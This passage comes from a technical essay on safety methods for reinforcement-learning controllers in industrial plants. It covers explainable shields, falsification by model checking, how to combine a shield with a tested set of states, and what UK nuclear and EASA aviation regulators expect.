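Engineers can also replace the network with something people can read, such as the 30-entry table for gear shifting. This is usually practical only with a few variables, and even then it can lose much of the network's advantage.

A readable approximation that runs alongside the network is a weaker tool. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025), Le, Shefin and colleagues group the states in recorded runs into clusters and draw a graph of how the policy moves between them. A program called a model checker then searches the graph for paths that break a safety requirement. If it finds one, it returns the path in a form people can follow.

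Le and colleagues conclude in that case that the policy is certainly unsafe. This seems too strong to me, because a path through clusters may join parts of different runs that could never follow each other in reality. They rightly caution that finding no violation does not show that the policy is safe, since the records may lack the runs in which it fails. Their method therefore continues with a search that concentrates on risky and poorly covered states, and it adds a fallback policy for high-risk states during operation. In two simulated navigation tasks and one of insulin dosing, the method found significantly more violations than searches based on uncertainty or fuzzing. For the restricted controller, it is a good way to look for faults in K, but its results don't justify adding anything to K.

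Readability may be more useful for the safety mechanism than for the policy. A shield is usually a very large table that shows which actions it permits but not why. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shield with small decision trees on three levels. Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle:

- The first tree classifies the situation as critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, so some actions are too risky.
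- The second shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
- The third shows what would happen otherwise: if the vehicle keeps its speed for one more step, even braking can no longer prevent a collision.

The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. An operator only needs to know why the shield blocked an action, which is far easier to explain than why the network selected a constant speed. A monitor that just reports "not in the tested set" cannot give that reason, because being untested is not a danger in itself.

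### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What engineers must know | What it guarantees | What retraining invalidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to tested combinations | The plant's response in the tests, and that the fallback works elsewhere | A statistical limit on failures in tested combinations | Longer trials and complete runs |
| Output limits | The effect of every permitted sequence of commands | Safety whatever the policy does | Nothing about safety |
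| Shield | A model of everything that affects safety | No violation, or limited risk at each decision, if the model is right | Nothing about safety |
| Formal analysis | The network and a model of the plant | The proved property, for that network and model | The whole proof |
| Readable replacement | A policy simple enough for a small table or tree | Commands that people can predict, but not a safe plant | The table, until engineers check it again |

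If a useful output limit exists, engineers should use it first. If not, and they have a good model of the plant, a shield or a proof is more attractive than testing every combination. Restriction to tested combinations is most valuable when the plant is hard to model, slow, safe to experiment on within limits, and usually in a small number of states. Fewer plants meet these conditions than the simplicity of the idea suggests, though many tanks, pumps and heating systems probably do.

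Engineers who have both a shield and a tested set can combine them in two ways. The first way is to permit an action only if both permit it. An error in one is then harmless as long as the other is right. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong about a given combination, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But the policy has fewer actions to choose from, and engineers must prune the result again because the intersection of two closed sets need not be closed. The second way is to permit an action if either permits it. This covers more states and needs no further pruning, but an error in either can cause harm. The first way suits a plant where failures are very serious, and the second suits one where they are mainly a nuisance.

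### What regulators ask for

Nuclear and aviation regulators have not yet published settled rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. According to Adelard, an AI system in UK nuclear practice would need the same two-part justification as other computer-based safety systems. The first part, production excellence, demonstrates good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a thorough assessment by people who were not involved in the development. Operators must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

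The conventional parts of the restricted controller could satisfy much of this. The monitor can be a table lookup and the fallback a hand-written rule, and engineers know how to specify, review and test both. Production excellence remains a problem for the network, because good practice for developing AI is still changing and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of the network. An independent team could repeat the trials behind K, which would help with the second part.

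The requirement on remaining risk gives legal weight to the objection that the restriction loses some of the controller's benefit. Adelard expects a justification to include a comparison with solutions that do not use AI. If the policy may act only in a few easy states and saves almost nothing, a regulator could reasonably ask why the operator does not just install the fallback. The operator therefore needs evidence of both safety and a worthwhile gain inside the tested region.

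Adelard's *Route Map* has a category for systems whose safety-related risk the rest of the plant can bound, such as limited control with hard limits and conventional monitors. The restricted controller fits this description fairly well. The *Route Map* places the nuclear industry early in the first of three phases. It puts the first acceptances for low-integrity uses in the second phase, which covers roughly one to five years, and critical systems in the third. These are a consultant's recommendations to the UK regulator, not the regulator's rules. Adelard also cites a 2024 joint paper by the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators, which sorts AI systems by their autonomy and the significance of their failures. Under that scheme, a policy that trims one valve within a tested region would face a much easier assessment than one that runs a plant.

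In Europe, aviation guidance is more detailed. In 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released a third issue of its concept paper on AI for a ten-week consultation. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. But EASA's first regulatory proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) described its approach as risk-based and focused on the whole life cycle, which would presumably include the retesting needed after wear or retraining.

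According to Christensen and colleagues, the second issue of the concept paper (2024) requires developers to give quantified limits on how much worse a trained model may do on new inputs than on those used in development. They must also verify the model against its requirements and show that it behaves stably across the whole operational design domain, including in rare cases. A finite set of tests cannot establish this for a large input space. Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety nets nevertheless meet the main objectives, because they check every input on a grid and correct every mistake, leaving no new inputs on which the network could do worse.

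The same reasoning would help a controller restricted to K, since the monitor never lets the network act on an untested combination. But the safety nets use a table of correct commands as their specification, and a reinforcement learning policy has no such table. Even if every test passes, the controller could still have a small failure rate on tested combinations, so the restriction can remove uncertainty only about untested ones. The fallback would also have to meet the requirements across the rest of the domain.

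The mapping is the researchers' own, and EASA has not endorsed it. It also leaves one gap under the draft third issue, which has separate objectives for deriving a limit on errors in advance and for verification afterwards. Christensen and colleagues regard this split as an advantage because checking the whole grid satisfies the second objective, but they acknowledge that the available theory gives limits too loose to satisfy the first for large networks. Restricting the controller to tested combinations would have the same difficulty, unless EASA accepted the monitor as a substitute for a prediction about the network.
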